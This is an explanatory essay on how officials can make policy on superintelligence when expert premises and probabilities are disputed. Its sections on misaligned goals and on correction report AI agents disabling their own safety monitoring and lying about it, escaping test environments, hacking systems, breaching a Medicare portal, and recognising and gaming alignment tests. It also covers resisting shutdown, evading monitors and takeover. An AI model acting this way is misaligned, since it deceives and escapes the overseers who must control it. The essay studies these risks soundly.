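# Making policy on superintelligence when the premises are disputed

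## What is the policy problem, and why is the uncertainty called deep?

Superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly all cognitive work. Nobody has built it yet, but Fortune (2025) listed Meta, Google DeepMind and OpenAI among the companies trying to. Some researchers, including people who have worked at such companies, think it could end in human extinction or leave people permanently without a say in their own future. Other experts call that speculation. Before anyone settles the argument, officials have to choose whether to ban the work, regulate it, fund more research or leave the companies alone.

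The New York City Council faced this problem on 5 October 2026, when all 51 members held a hearing on a package of AI bills. Gioino (2026) reported in *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* that Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, told them humanity will more likely than not lose control of advanced AI on the current path. Alex Turner, who left Google DeepMind in June, put the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three". OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not say how big the risk was.

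Coxon had first given his warning in September, when he resigned from Anthropic, and members of Congress drew very different conclusions from it. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar were preparing a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Representative Nathaniel Moran wanted prudent lawmaking that would let AI flourish. A senior Democrat, speaking anonymously, thought Coxon was wrong. *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* (Constantin, 2026) reported that President Trump had no concerns about extinction. A few days later, *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) found the legislature divided.

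### What the argument claims

Writers on superintelligence set different thresholds for it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, defines it as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), defines it as a system more capable than large organisations of people. Fortune's definition requires a system to outperform the whole of humanity at most tasks. Two experts who give different dates for superintelligence may therefore be using different definitions.

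An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The definition goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2002, and *Existential Risk* specifies that the extinction must be premature. The reason, Greaves explains in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, is that humanity will die out eventually, at the latest when the universe runs down, so the catastrophe would be dying out early.

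The loss of prospects is harder to define. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne count three outcomes as existential catastrophes: extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a loss of autonomy so complete that people can no longer make meaningful choices. They exclude a loss of control in which AI systems hold political power but may still let people run their private lives. Coxon's "more likely than not" refers to this loss of control, which is not an existential catastrophe by their definition, though he added that extinction could follow. Turner's one-in-three estimate is for a takeover, which may or may not lead to any of the three outcomes.

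Cappelen and colleagues reduce the argument for existential risk from AI to two premises:

1. AI systems will become extremely powerful.
2. If AI systems become extremely powerful, they will destroy humanity or take away its power to decide its own future.

If both premises are true, the conclusion follows, so the dispute is over whether they are. "Extremely powerful" means capable enough to threaten humanity's survival, and Cappelen and colleagues think that roughly human-level systems might qualify. The argument can therefore hold without superintelligence, although most of the policy proposals address superintelligence.

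The time frame of the premises matters to an official. Cappelen and colleagues have the next few thousand years in mind, while Coxon wrote that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of this decade. Somebody could accept the argument over millennia and see no reason in it to vote for a bill this year. It also matters that the first premise can fail either because the science proves too hard or because governments ban the research. Officials' decisions therefore help determine whether the premise is true, and an expert has to guess those decisions before estimating the probability of catastrophe. This means officials cannot simply ask for that probability and then decide what to do about it.

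### Kinds of uncertainty

Most later discussion starts from a distinction the economist Frank Knight drew in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). He used "risk" for cases where people know how outcomes are spread over a group of similar instances, either by calculation, as with dice, or from past records, as with insurance. He used "uncertainty" for cases where nobody can form such a group, usually because the situation is "in a high degree unique". The arrival of superintelligence is unique in this way, since it has never happened and there is no record of how often it went badly.

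Knight also noticed that people facing a unique case produce a number anyway. They express their confidence as so many successes in so many trials, and then feel about it as they would about any other probability. Turner's "one in three" has this form. It is useful to the council as a measure of how worried a well-informed person is, but it isn't based on a count of cases.

In Knight's account, grouping also lets losses average out, so an insurer covering ten thousand houses need not care much which of them burns. Even a private person seldom has reason to treat one gamble in isolation, since other gambles will offset it. Knight allowed one exception, a decision that stakes a person's whole fortune or life. An existential risk puts everyone in that position together, with no one outside the group to share the loss.

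John Maynard Keynes made a similar point in *The General Theory of Employment* (1937) about the prospect of a European war, the price of copper in twenty years and the obsolescence of a new invention: "We simply do not know." He added that people have to act anyway, and that they do so as if they had multiplied every advantage and disadvantage by its probability and added up the results.

Many economists have rejected the distinction. They argue that anyone who boards a plane or takes a dangerous job acts as if they had a probability in mind, and that an observer can infer it from the choice. This is true, but it does not show that the probability deserves any weight. A person forced to bet on the borders of Europe in the year 2300 would also reveal odds, and it would be strange to plan a defence budget around them.

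Several conditions lie between knowing a probability and knowing nothing, and people in the AI debate often call all of them "uncertainty."

| Kind | What the decision-maker has | Everyday example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | The possible outcomes and the probability of each | A life insurer's payouts next year on its 40-year-old customers | How often a spam filter blocks a genuine email, counted over millions of messages |
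| Bounded uncertainty | The outcomes, and a range within which each probability lies | A surveyor's view that an old roof has a 10% to 30% chance of leaking this winter | Testers' view that determined users will get past a chatbot's safeguards in 1% to 5% of attempts |
| Knightian uncertainty | The outcomes, but no probabilities | Whether two people who met last week will be friends in thirty years | Whether AI progress will speed up, hold steady or stall short of superintelligence |
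| Ignorance | Not even a full list of outcomes | What a newborn child will worry about at fifty | What a system far more capable than any group of people could do that nobody has yet imagined |
| Deep uncertainty | No known or agreed model, probabilities or valuation of outcomes | A couple arguing over whether to emigrate, who differ on the job's prospects, on how the children would cope and on how much money matters | Whether to ban the development of superintelligence |

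The last row comes from a field called decision making under deep uncertainty, which developed around problems such as climate change and water supply. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines uncertainty as deep when experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, the model that describes how the system works, the probabilities to put into it, or how to value the outcomes. In superintelligence policy, all three are unknown or disputed.

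The first uncertainty is in the model of AI progress. Genewein and colleagues estimate that "effective compute", which combines better chips, more spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year (1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25, rounded down). Over ten years, that is a factor of ten billion. At fivefold a year the factor would be about ten million, and at twentyfold about ten trillion, so a fairly modest disagreement about the annual rate becomes a millionfold disagreement over the decade. The effect of compute on ability is even harder to forecast. AI will improve slowly if each further step in ability takes exponentially more compute, but explosively if ability grows in proportion to compute, and faster still if AI speeds up AI research. Physical or economic limits could also flatten the curve. Genewein and colleagues leave all of this open, along with the possibility that human-level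 AI turns out to be a "normal technology" whose effects are no larger than those of the internet. They warn that with growth of this kind, the mean or median forecast may be of little use to a decision-maker.

People who disagree about the model are unlikely to agree on the probabilities. They also value the outcomes differently, because some count only people alive now, while others also count all the future generations that extinction would prevent.

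Disagreement alone is enough to make uncertainty deep. Turner has a definite probability in mind, and the Democrat who thinks Coxon is wrong presumably has a much lower one. Neither has to feel especially uncertain, but the official who has to listen to both, with no accepted way of choosing between them, faces deep uncertainty.

### Expected value and its missing inputs

The standard tool for decisions under risk is expected value, the sum of each outcome's value times its probability. Suppose a town has a 1% chance each year of a flood that would do £50 million of damage. A wall that would certainly prevent the damage costs £300,000 a year.

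Without the wall: 0.01 × £50 million = £500,000 expected loss a year  
With the wall: 0 × £50 million + £300,000 = £300,000 a year

The town should build the wall. To do the same calculation for a ban on superintelligence, an official would need the probability of catastrophe with and without the ban, the size of the loss, and the cost of the ban.

Knight's problem means that the first of these can't be estimated. The probability with a ban is harder still, because it depends on who else joins. Scher and colleagues, who favour a halt, think that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. The size of the loss depends on whether future generations count. The cost of a ban is also hard to estimate, even though economists estimate the costs of regulation all the time. The largest cost would be the benefits of the AI that nobody then builds,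 and these depend on how powerful it would have become, which is the first premise again. An official who is sure that AI will soon plateau should expect the ban to prevent little harm and forgo little benefit, while one who expects enormous capability has to put a large figure on both.

### Three disputes and two errors

People who argue about policy on superintelligence often disagree about three things at once: whether the premises are true, how much evidence a government needs before it acts, and which downsides are acceptable. Those who agree on the premises can still disagree about the other two.

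Two legislators could both put the chance of extinction at 10%, a figure that Scher and colleagues attribute to many experts, and still disagree about what evidence justifies a law. One thinks expert judgement is enough, while the other wants a demonstrated failure, or at least a measurement that outsiders can repeat, before the state stops a lawful business. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher at the New York hearing, told the council that the companies' ability to notice misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, was already poor and would get much worse. A legislator who believes him will not be much reassured by a shortage of observed failures. The more sceptical one can answer that it is hard to base a law on a fear that persists without evidence.

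Even if the two legislators agree that the evidence is good enough, they can still disagree about which drawbacks to accept. Scher and colleagues hold that a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, and they propose a worldwide halt led by the United States and China. It would prohibit any training run above 10^24 arithmetic operations, a scale that models such as DeepSeek-R1 had already passed. They acknowledge that the halt would forgo useful AI, cost industry and investors money, give up the American lead and open some paths to authoritarian rule. One legislator might accept those drawbacks, while the other, who also puts the chance of extinction at 10%, may think that a coalition of states with the power to monitor chips and forbid research is too dangerous to create.

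Scher and colleagues reply that society already takes stringent precautions against far smaller dangers. Their example is the nuclear industry, where the accidents being guarded against are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. This is a strong point about consistency, but it depends on the two probabilities being the same kind of thing. Nuclear engineers base theirs largely on records of how often pumps and valves fail, whereas the 10% summarises opinions. A legislator who hesitates over the comparison may therefore be returning to the dispute about evidence without realising it.

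People who disagree about the premises can also agree on policy. The Democrat who thought Coxon was wrong still supported a special congressional committee on AI. Scher and colleagues expect some people who don't fear misalignment to favour a halt because they worry about mass unemployment or about criminals with powerful tools.

The government can err by taking costly action against a danger that was never there, or by failing to act against a real one. A weak measure may not avoid either error, since it can burden companies for years and still not prevent the catastrophe. It will also not always be clear afterward whether the government made an error. If countries ban superintelligence and nothing terrible happens, the people living under the ban will not know whether it prevented a catastrophe or the danger never existed.

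## Which assumptions do superintelligence arguments rest on, and how far can they be tested?

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's two premises are too broad to check against evidence, because each bundles together claims that could be true or false separately. Most arguments about superintelligence rely on some or all of these assumptions:

1. AI can far exceed people across the board.
2. AI will speed up its own development.
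3. Such systems will pursue goals their makers did not intend.
4. They could defeat human attempts to correct them.
5. Institutions will not respond in time.

Some versions of the argument need fewer assumptions. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for a treaty under which no country would develop superintelligence. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) breaks Yudkowsky and Soares's case into four claims: current techniques can reach superintelligence, the resulting systems will not be aligned with human survival, a misaligned superintelligence would overpower human oversight, and the first lethal failure would be final. Self-improvement is not one of them. If a company could reach superintelligence just by buying more chips,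 the rest of the argument would be unchanged.

Barrett and colleagues add that a government deciding on the treaty would also need to believe that a treaty is the best way to avert the catastrophe and that it is needed now. The book argues for these two claims far less fully.

### AI can far exceed people across the board

The case for this assumption starts from the limits of the human brain. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse 2025), a paper on how to get ready for very fast AI progress, points out that evolution did not shape brains for science, and that no person can spend the equivalent of a million years studying one branch of mathematics. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that language models learn roughly 100,000 times less efficiently than people, measured by computation. They see this as room for improvement, since models already beat experts on some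 tests despite learning so inefficiently. When they wrote, the best models had gone in eighteen months from little better than guessing on doctoral-level science questions to outscoring people with doctorates. By November 2026, AI had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open since 1859.

Most of the doubt is about the words "across the board". The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues) described systems that answered expert mathematics questions but struggled to count the objects in a picture, reason about physical space or recover from simple mistakes in a long task.

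In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) raises a different doubt, about whether intelligence grows in proportion to computing power. Decades of exponential growth in computing power have brought at best linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown at the same rate, computers in 2022 would have been 33 million times more intelligent than in 1972, and Thorstad thinks anyone who believes they were should explain what that means.

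Linear gains can still produce machines that outperform people. Chess programs improved in this way, and no human can now beat the best of them. Thorstad's evidence is a reason to expect superintelligence later, or at greater cost. It is stronger evidence against AI with thousands of times human intelligence than against AI that is simply better than people at everything.

Researchers can test this assumption one field at a time, and most of the results should arrive before any disaster. METR, an organisation that measures what AI can do on its own, tracks the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. According to *METR Time Horizons*, that length now doubles about every 3.5 months, or grows about tenfold a year. METR's earlier estimate was 7 months, or about threefold a year. If models went on to do a year's unfamiliar work better than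 the best people in nearly every profession, the assumption would be true. If task length levelled off while companies kept spending more, sceptics would have a strong case. Officials cannot safely wait until AI surpasses people at everything, because a system could become dangerously good at hacking and persuasion while it was still bad at bookkeeping.

### AI will speed up its own development

In 1966, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine far better than people at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can, because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. Those machines could then design even better ones, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion".

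A loop of this kind can also fizzle. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the Xerox 914, a photocopier released in 1959. It saved researchers trips to the library, including Xerox's own researchers, who could then work slightly faster on the next photocopier. No photocopier explosion followed, because each improvement gave the next one only a tiny push. Whether AI is different depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Economists often describe this with an equation:

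growth rate of technology = α × S^λ ÷ A^β

S is research effort, A is the level of technology, and α is a constant. λ is below 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's work, and β measures how much harder new ideas are to find once people have found the easy ones. For the whole economy, MacAskill and Moorhouse use λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4. At those values, each time technology doubles, the same research effort produces about a fifth as much growth. Keeping growth steady takes roughly nine times as much research effort (2^(2.4 ÷ 0.75) ≈ 9.2).

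With ordinary technology, somebody has to hire those extra researchers, but improved AI does the research itself. Growth then speeds up only if each improvement supplies more research effort than the next one needs. AI research has already used up some easy gains, such as deleting duplicated text from training data. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) expresses the balance between effort supplied and effort needed as a single number, r. Each 1% added to all the research done so far changes the growth rate by r − 1 percent, so growth speeds up by 0.2% if r is 1.2 and slows by 0.2% if r is 0.8. The loop sustains itself only when r is above 1. MacAskill and Moorhouse think, based on past gains in software, that a self-sustaining loop is about as likely as not.

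A literal explosion, in which ability reaches infinity on some date, is harder to achieve. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) proves that huge gains are not enough, because the time needed to build each generation must also shrink so quickly that infinitely many generations fit into a finite period. If each generation still takes six months, ability can't reach infinity by any date, however large the gain per generation. Even without a literal explosion, a thousandfold improvement in two years would be a problem for officials.

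In one model by Nick Bostrom, intelligence grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad argues that growth even approaching this would be extraordinary and needs extraordinary evidence. Steep growth curves have misled people before. A famous 1960 paper extrapolated the world's population to infinity in 2026, but in 2019 the United Nations projected that it would level off at around 11 billion.

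Thorstad also expects AI research to get harder, as research in other fields has. After adjusting for inflation, a billion dollars of research produced more than forty new drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. The research effort needed for each doubling of transistor counts rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. A single bottleneck can also limit the speed of a whole process. If the steps that take nine-tenths of the time become instant and the rest take as long as before, the process runs only ten times faster.

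He finds the philosophers' defences weak. David Chalmers claims that more intelligent designers always build proportionately more intelligent machines, but his only example is Alan Turing, who worked when nearly all the easy discoveries had yet to be made. Bostrom derives explosive growth by assuming that computers improved at a steady rate under roughly constant effort, but that effort had multiplied.

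MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument withstands much of this because it does not depend on an intelligence explosion. Their equation accounts for research getting harder, and they calculate that a century of progress in one decade would take about 600 times today's research effort. They then suppose that AI matches the total output of human researchers, that the feedback loop fails and that training runs stop growing. More efficient and more numerous copies of the AI would still increase research effort about fivefold a year, or ten-millionfold over the decade.

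The weak point is the assumption that a vast increase in thinking can replace laboratory work and the time experiments take. In a footnote, the paper tries a different equation, in which extra researchers first take on the work that is easy to divide, then mostly wait for experiments. Under this equation, ten million times the research effort raises the growth rate only about thirteenfold, from 1.5% to 19.6% a year. The paper concedes that the case for a century of progress in a decade then "no longer seems clear", especially if ideas are also getting harder to find.

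Evidence from Google DeepMind in late 2026 is mixed on whether AI is speeding up its own development. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026) reported that the lab had seen no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. The lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the lab credited to more computing power and organisational investment. But in an interview covered in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, November 2026), the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains.

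Kavukcuoglu may have been speaking loosely, or things may have changed within weeks. But both statements could also be true. If ideas keep getting harder to find, a lab may need a lot of help from AI just to maintain its old rate of improvement. AI would then be a major factor in the gains without speeding them up.

OpenAI's figures are harder to reconcile with steady progress. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), the company published its record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. METR used these data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) to calculate that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which predict loss from the amount of computation and data, would suggest a slowdown, so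 more computing power alone is an unlikely explanation. The data don't show that AI produced the improvement, since people might have had the ideas behind it.

An earlier acceleration in AI progress is a reason to be cautious about treating faster progress as evidence that AI is improving itself. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the research group Epoch AI found that progress sped up around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering. Over the same few months, engineers changed how they trained models and let them use more computation per answer, which could explain the speed-up without self-improvement. One of Epoch AI's four measures, built from tests that give a model five tries and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

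A cleaner test would hold staff and computing power fixed and see whether progress kept accelerating as AI took over more of the research. If AI did nearly all of the research and the rate of progress stayed constant, the assumption would look wrong. Companies could run much of this test now. Outsiders can see only the results that companies choose to publish, and if AI did begin to accelerate its own development, there might be little time to act on them.

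### Such systems will pursue goals their makers did not intend

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) traces the standard argument to two of Bostrom's ideas. The orthogonality thesis holds that any level of intelligence can go with any final goal, so a more intelligent system is not necessarily kinder. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that the same intermediate steps, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources, are useful for very different final goals. Bostrom's example is an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible, which kills people so that they cannot turn it off. Marvin Minsky imagined a machine that takes over the Earth's resources to build computers for proving the Riemann hypothesis.

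Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the argument starts from how companies make AI. A model's goals emerge from training, not from instructions that engineers write down. Training adjusts an enormous set of numbers until the model performs well, and nobody can yet read the resulting goals off those numbers. A powerful system could be lethal without being hostile, because if it were indifferent to people it would have no reason to spare them.

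The clearest laboratory evidence that AI systems can learn goals nobody intended comes from agents (AI systems that take actions) in simple games. In CoinRun, agents learned to reach a coin that always sat at the end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agents often ran to the end anyway. Barrett and colleagues note that experts dispute whether results from such narrow systems apply to language models.

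Companies now have examples of AI agents misbehaving in working systems. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Fortune, October 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases involving its agents by mid-October 2026. A few days later, OpenAI described two cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. According to *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, October 2026), the company thought this could be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

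These cases show that AI systems sometimes do what their makers did not want, but not that the systems have lasting goals of their own. An agent that disables a monitor because the monitor is delaying a job is overeager, and better training might correct that. But if a system aimed to escape supervision, the same training might only teach it to hide that aim.

The assumption is so hard to test because a model could hide the behaviour being tested for. Bengio and colleagues class loss of control as a malfunction, alongside ordinary unreliability. They report that models more often tell tests apart from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. In November 2026 METR published work by Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor on 19 tests of alignment and 36 tests of capability. Recent models could increasingly tell the two kinds apart,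 often because the setting looked fake or the task looked like a trap. Good behaviour in an alignment test is weak evidence of alignment if the model has recognised the test.

A critic can fairly object that the assumption now fits any observation, because its defenders can read bad behavior as evidence of bad goals and good behavior as an attempt to hide them. Examining models' internals could provide a test. If one group of researchers secretly trained unwanted goals into some models, and another group could reliably find them by this method, then finding no such goals in a new model would count against the assumption. No existing method is that reliable. New kinds of training might also avoid the problem, since Yudkowsky and Soares's claim covers only AI built with current techniques.

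The strongest evidence for the other side would be a system that pursued the same forbidden aim across many unrelated tasks. People could catch such a system while it was still weak enough to stop, but a more capable one would have good reason to avoid being caught.

### They could defeat human attempts to correct them

A badly misaligned system can do great harm only if people cannot switch it off. Yudkowsky and Soares think people could not, because a superintelligence would act faster than human institutions and could evade containment. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat "the world", a team of tens of thousands of people who analysed and voted on moves suggested by four strong players. The team's numbers did not make up for Kasparov's greater skill. The comparison is limited, though, because chess has fixed rules and players cannot switch off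 their opponent.

Thorstad argues that this assumption is much harder to defend without explosive growth. If AI improves slowly, rivals have time to compete and people have time to learn, so one system is less likely to dominate. Its powers would also be more ordinary, such as hacking, money and influence. He wants a detailed account of how these would end humanity, since even the deliberate misuse of every nuclear weapon would probably fall far short of that. This is a good argument about extinction, but it is weaker against loss of control, because a system could hold power without killing everybody, as many dictators have.

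Reuters reported in December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed cases of agents escaping test environments and hacking other systems. Containment can therefore fail against systems well short of superintelligence. People detected these escapes and survived them, but companies can only disclose escapes that someone noticed.

Engineers can test parts of this assumption now by attacking their own controls. In September 2026 METR set out what would have to be true for a monitor that blocks an agent's individual actions to be effective, along with the evidence for each claim and the remaining gaps. Successful attacks on such monitors would be evidence for the assumption, and monitors that withstood many determined attempts would be evidence against it. But all these tests use systems that people can still control. Testing a superintelligence would require building one, and we could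 prove conclusively that it could defeat correction only if it did so. Engineers usually learn from failures, but as Yudkowsky and Soares's point about the first lethal failure implies, there might be nobody left to learn from this one.

### Institutions will not respond in time

MacAskill and Moorhouse ask readers to imagine everything that happened between 1925 and 2025 happening in ten years. At that pace, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert wrote afterwards that a decision forced within 24 hours would have been quite different and far riskier. Some delays come from procedural rules, such as notice periods, which faster AI does not shorten. During the pandemic, the American drug regulator held a key vaccine meeting almost a month after the trial results came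 out, possibly because it must give 15 days' notice of such meetings.

An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026, and the government did not hear about it until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026).

However, institutions have already acted, and earlier than the assumption might suggest. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks of more capable models, and a few jurisdictions have begun to turn such practices into law, though most of the measures remain voluntary. States have also signed treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

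Some critics think governments pay too much attention to warnings of extinction from AI. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, complain that these warnings already steer policy. They cite a speech in which Ursula von der Leyen repeated one to the European Parliament, and a Californian safety bill that the governor vetoed. If they are right, institutions are more alert than this assumption supposes, but neither the speech nor the vetoed bill placed any limits on AI systems.

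Officials can gather evidence on this assumption before the harm occurs by measuring how long it takes to get from an incident to a binding rule, and whether companies obey the rule. Long delays would support the assumption, while a regulator halting a dangerous release within days would count against it. Measurements taken at today's pace of AI progress may be a poor guide if progress becomes much faster. Whether a response comes in time also depends on how quickly AI improves, since taking three years to respond is fine if the danger is thirty years away. Officials who believe the assumption can also try to make it false, for example by making rules faster.

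### Assumptions that authors leave unstated

Bareis and colleagues examined what scholars assume when they write about AI escaping human control. In September 2024 they searched Scopus and Web of Science, two databases of academic journals, and found 233 records. They removed 45 duplicates, read the remaining abstracts, picked 110 articles to read in full and dropped 29 that did not meet their criteria. At least two of the three reviewers read each of the final 81.

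Bareis and colleagues found that many authors treat AI as a competitor of human beings and infer general ability from performance in games and on benchmarks. A considerable share define dangerous AI by consciousness, sentience or autonomy, and tend to assume, without showing how, that software will acquire these. Articles often include calculated dates and probabilities. Almost none discuss chips, electricity, investment, politics or who owns the infrastructure, so AI seems to improve by itself. Bareis and colleagues conclude that these futures are speculative worries that policymakers need not prioritise. They suggest questions for readers to ask, such as what kind of growth an author assumes and whether the author gains from drawing attention to AI.

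The objection that superintelligence arguments overlook infrastructure is serious, because larger training runs need new power stations, but it does not apply to every argument. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the biggest training runs can grow roughly 10,000-fold before they reach limits on power and other inputs, and they also consider shortages of chips and data. The paperclip argument requires only a system that is very good at reaching its goal, not a conscious one.

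The 81 articles are also an incomplete guide to the current debate. The search predates the agent incidents and left out the books, blogs and commentaries where, as Bareis and colleagues acknowledge, most of the debate happens. Readers have good reason not to take an assumption on trust when a scholar hasn't argued for it, but the lack of an argument isn't evidence that the assumption is false.

### Catastrophe without superintelligence

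Kasirzadeh discusses economics and politics, and arrives at a different kind of catastrophe from the usual one. In the usual story, which she calls "decisive", a superintelligence causes an abrupt, large-scale event that ends humanity or ruins its prospects. Her "accumulative" alternative is that smaller harms from many AI systems weaken a society's ability to recover, until a further shock causes a collapse that it cannot reverse. She compares this to climate change, in which each emission seems minor.

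Her example takes place in 2040. AI-generated propaganda has left people unable to agree on what is true. Household devices are easy to hack, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then a cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and countries preoccupied with their own emergencies fail to cooperate and slide into war.

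In the accumulative hypothesis, people do much of the harm on purpose, using AI as a tool. No system has to be superintelligent, improve itself or have a secret aim, and humanity never loses a contest with a machine. The hypothesis therefore needs only the assumption about institutions from the list, but it depends on that one much more heavily, because governments would have years to respond to visible damage. It also adds the assumption that modern societies are so closely connected that damage spreads faster than they can repair it.

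The collapse must also be permanent, which is the hardest part to believe. Civilisations have collapsed before, and people have recovered. Kasirzadeh replies that earlier societies were far less connected, and notes how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains around the world. But the world recovered from that shock too. Under Cappelen and colleagues' definition, such a collapse would be existential only if it drastically reduced the population for thousands of years, and Kasirzadeh's scenario doesn't explain why recovery would take that long.

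Kasirzadeh recommends central controls for decisive risk, like those on nuclear weapons. She wants a network of regulators for accumulative risk, in which each regulator watches one sector and shares what it finds, as financial regulators do. An official who thinks superintelligence is impossible could still want that network. The network would collect evidence early, since the smaller harms are visible as they happen, but nobody knows how many of them a society can absorb.

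### How early the evidence can arrive

The assumptions about ability and goals each have two rows in the table because researchers have tested a modest version of each but not the full version.

| How testable | Assumption | Would count for it | Would count against it | Could this come before the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largely tested | AI can beat experts at some hard intellectual work | New results in fields where experts were stuck | Successes that turn out to be copied from people | Yes, it has |
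| Largely tested | AI systems sometimes act against their makers' intentions | Published incidents | Incidents that turn out to be people's instructions, correctly followed | Yes, it has |
| Partly testable now | AI can far exceed people across the board | Better work than the best people's in nearly every profession | A plateau despite rising spending | Mostly, but dangerous abilities may arrive first |
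| Partly testable now | AI will speed up its own development | Accelerating progress with staff and computing power held fixed | Level progress after AI takes over the research | Yes, but perhaps only just, and inside companies |
| Partly testable now | Institutions will not respond in time | Long delays between incidents and binding rules | A regulator halting a dangerous release within days | Yes, though only at today's pace |
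| Testable only late | AI systems will have lasting goals that their makers did not intend | The same forbidden aim across many unrelated tasks | A proven method of reading goals that finds none | Only if people catch it in a weak system, or learn to read goals |
| Testable only late | AI systems could defeat human correction | Repeated escapes from strong controls | Controls that hold against ever more capable systems | In part, but the conclusive evidence would be the harm itself |

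## Can anyone estimate the probability well enough to guide policy?

Officials who cannot wait for conclusive evidence can ask well-informed people how likely a catastrophe is. Turner told the New York City Council that the chance of an AI takeover was about one in three, and Scher and colleagues attribute a 10% estimate for extinction to many experts. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should ignore numbers like these. They object to a government restricting its citizens based on a number that nobody can justify, but they don't mind people forecasting extinction as an academic exercise.

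### Past cases and theory

Most estimates of risk come from counting past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's chance of crashing from the records of similar drivers, called the reference class. The insurer has to decide which drivers count as similar, but that choice might change the estimate by only 20% or so. The choice of reference class matters more in politics. When Greece seemed likely to leave the euro in 2015, no country had ever done so. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, argued that forecasters could still compare Greece's situation with failed negotiations, countries leaving international agreements, or forced changes of currency.

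To estimate the probability that AI will cause extinction, people have used animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people as comparisons. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone can build superintelligence or would lose control of it, which is mostly what a forecaster needs to know. They accept that AI differs from the Greek case only in degree, but they think the difference is large enough to make a numerical estimate worthless.

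Even plentiful data may not make an estimate much more reliable. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, gives the example of terrorism. Researchers recorded the deaths in more than 13,000 attacks over fifty years and found a regular pattern in how rare the deadlier attacks were. Extending that pattern to an attack that kills everyone gives a 3-in-a-billion chance of extinction by terrorism in the next fifty years. But the world's population is millions of times larger than the death toll of any attack in the data. If the pattern changes slightly somewhere in that gap, the true chance could be a thousand times lower, and a new kind of weapon could make it much higher. For AI, there are far fewer deaths to count, and they involve today's systems rather than the future ones people fear.

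A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has watched an asteroid destroy a civilisation, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can calculate from them how often large ones should occur. They can also use data from nuclear tests to estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin the world's harvests.

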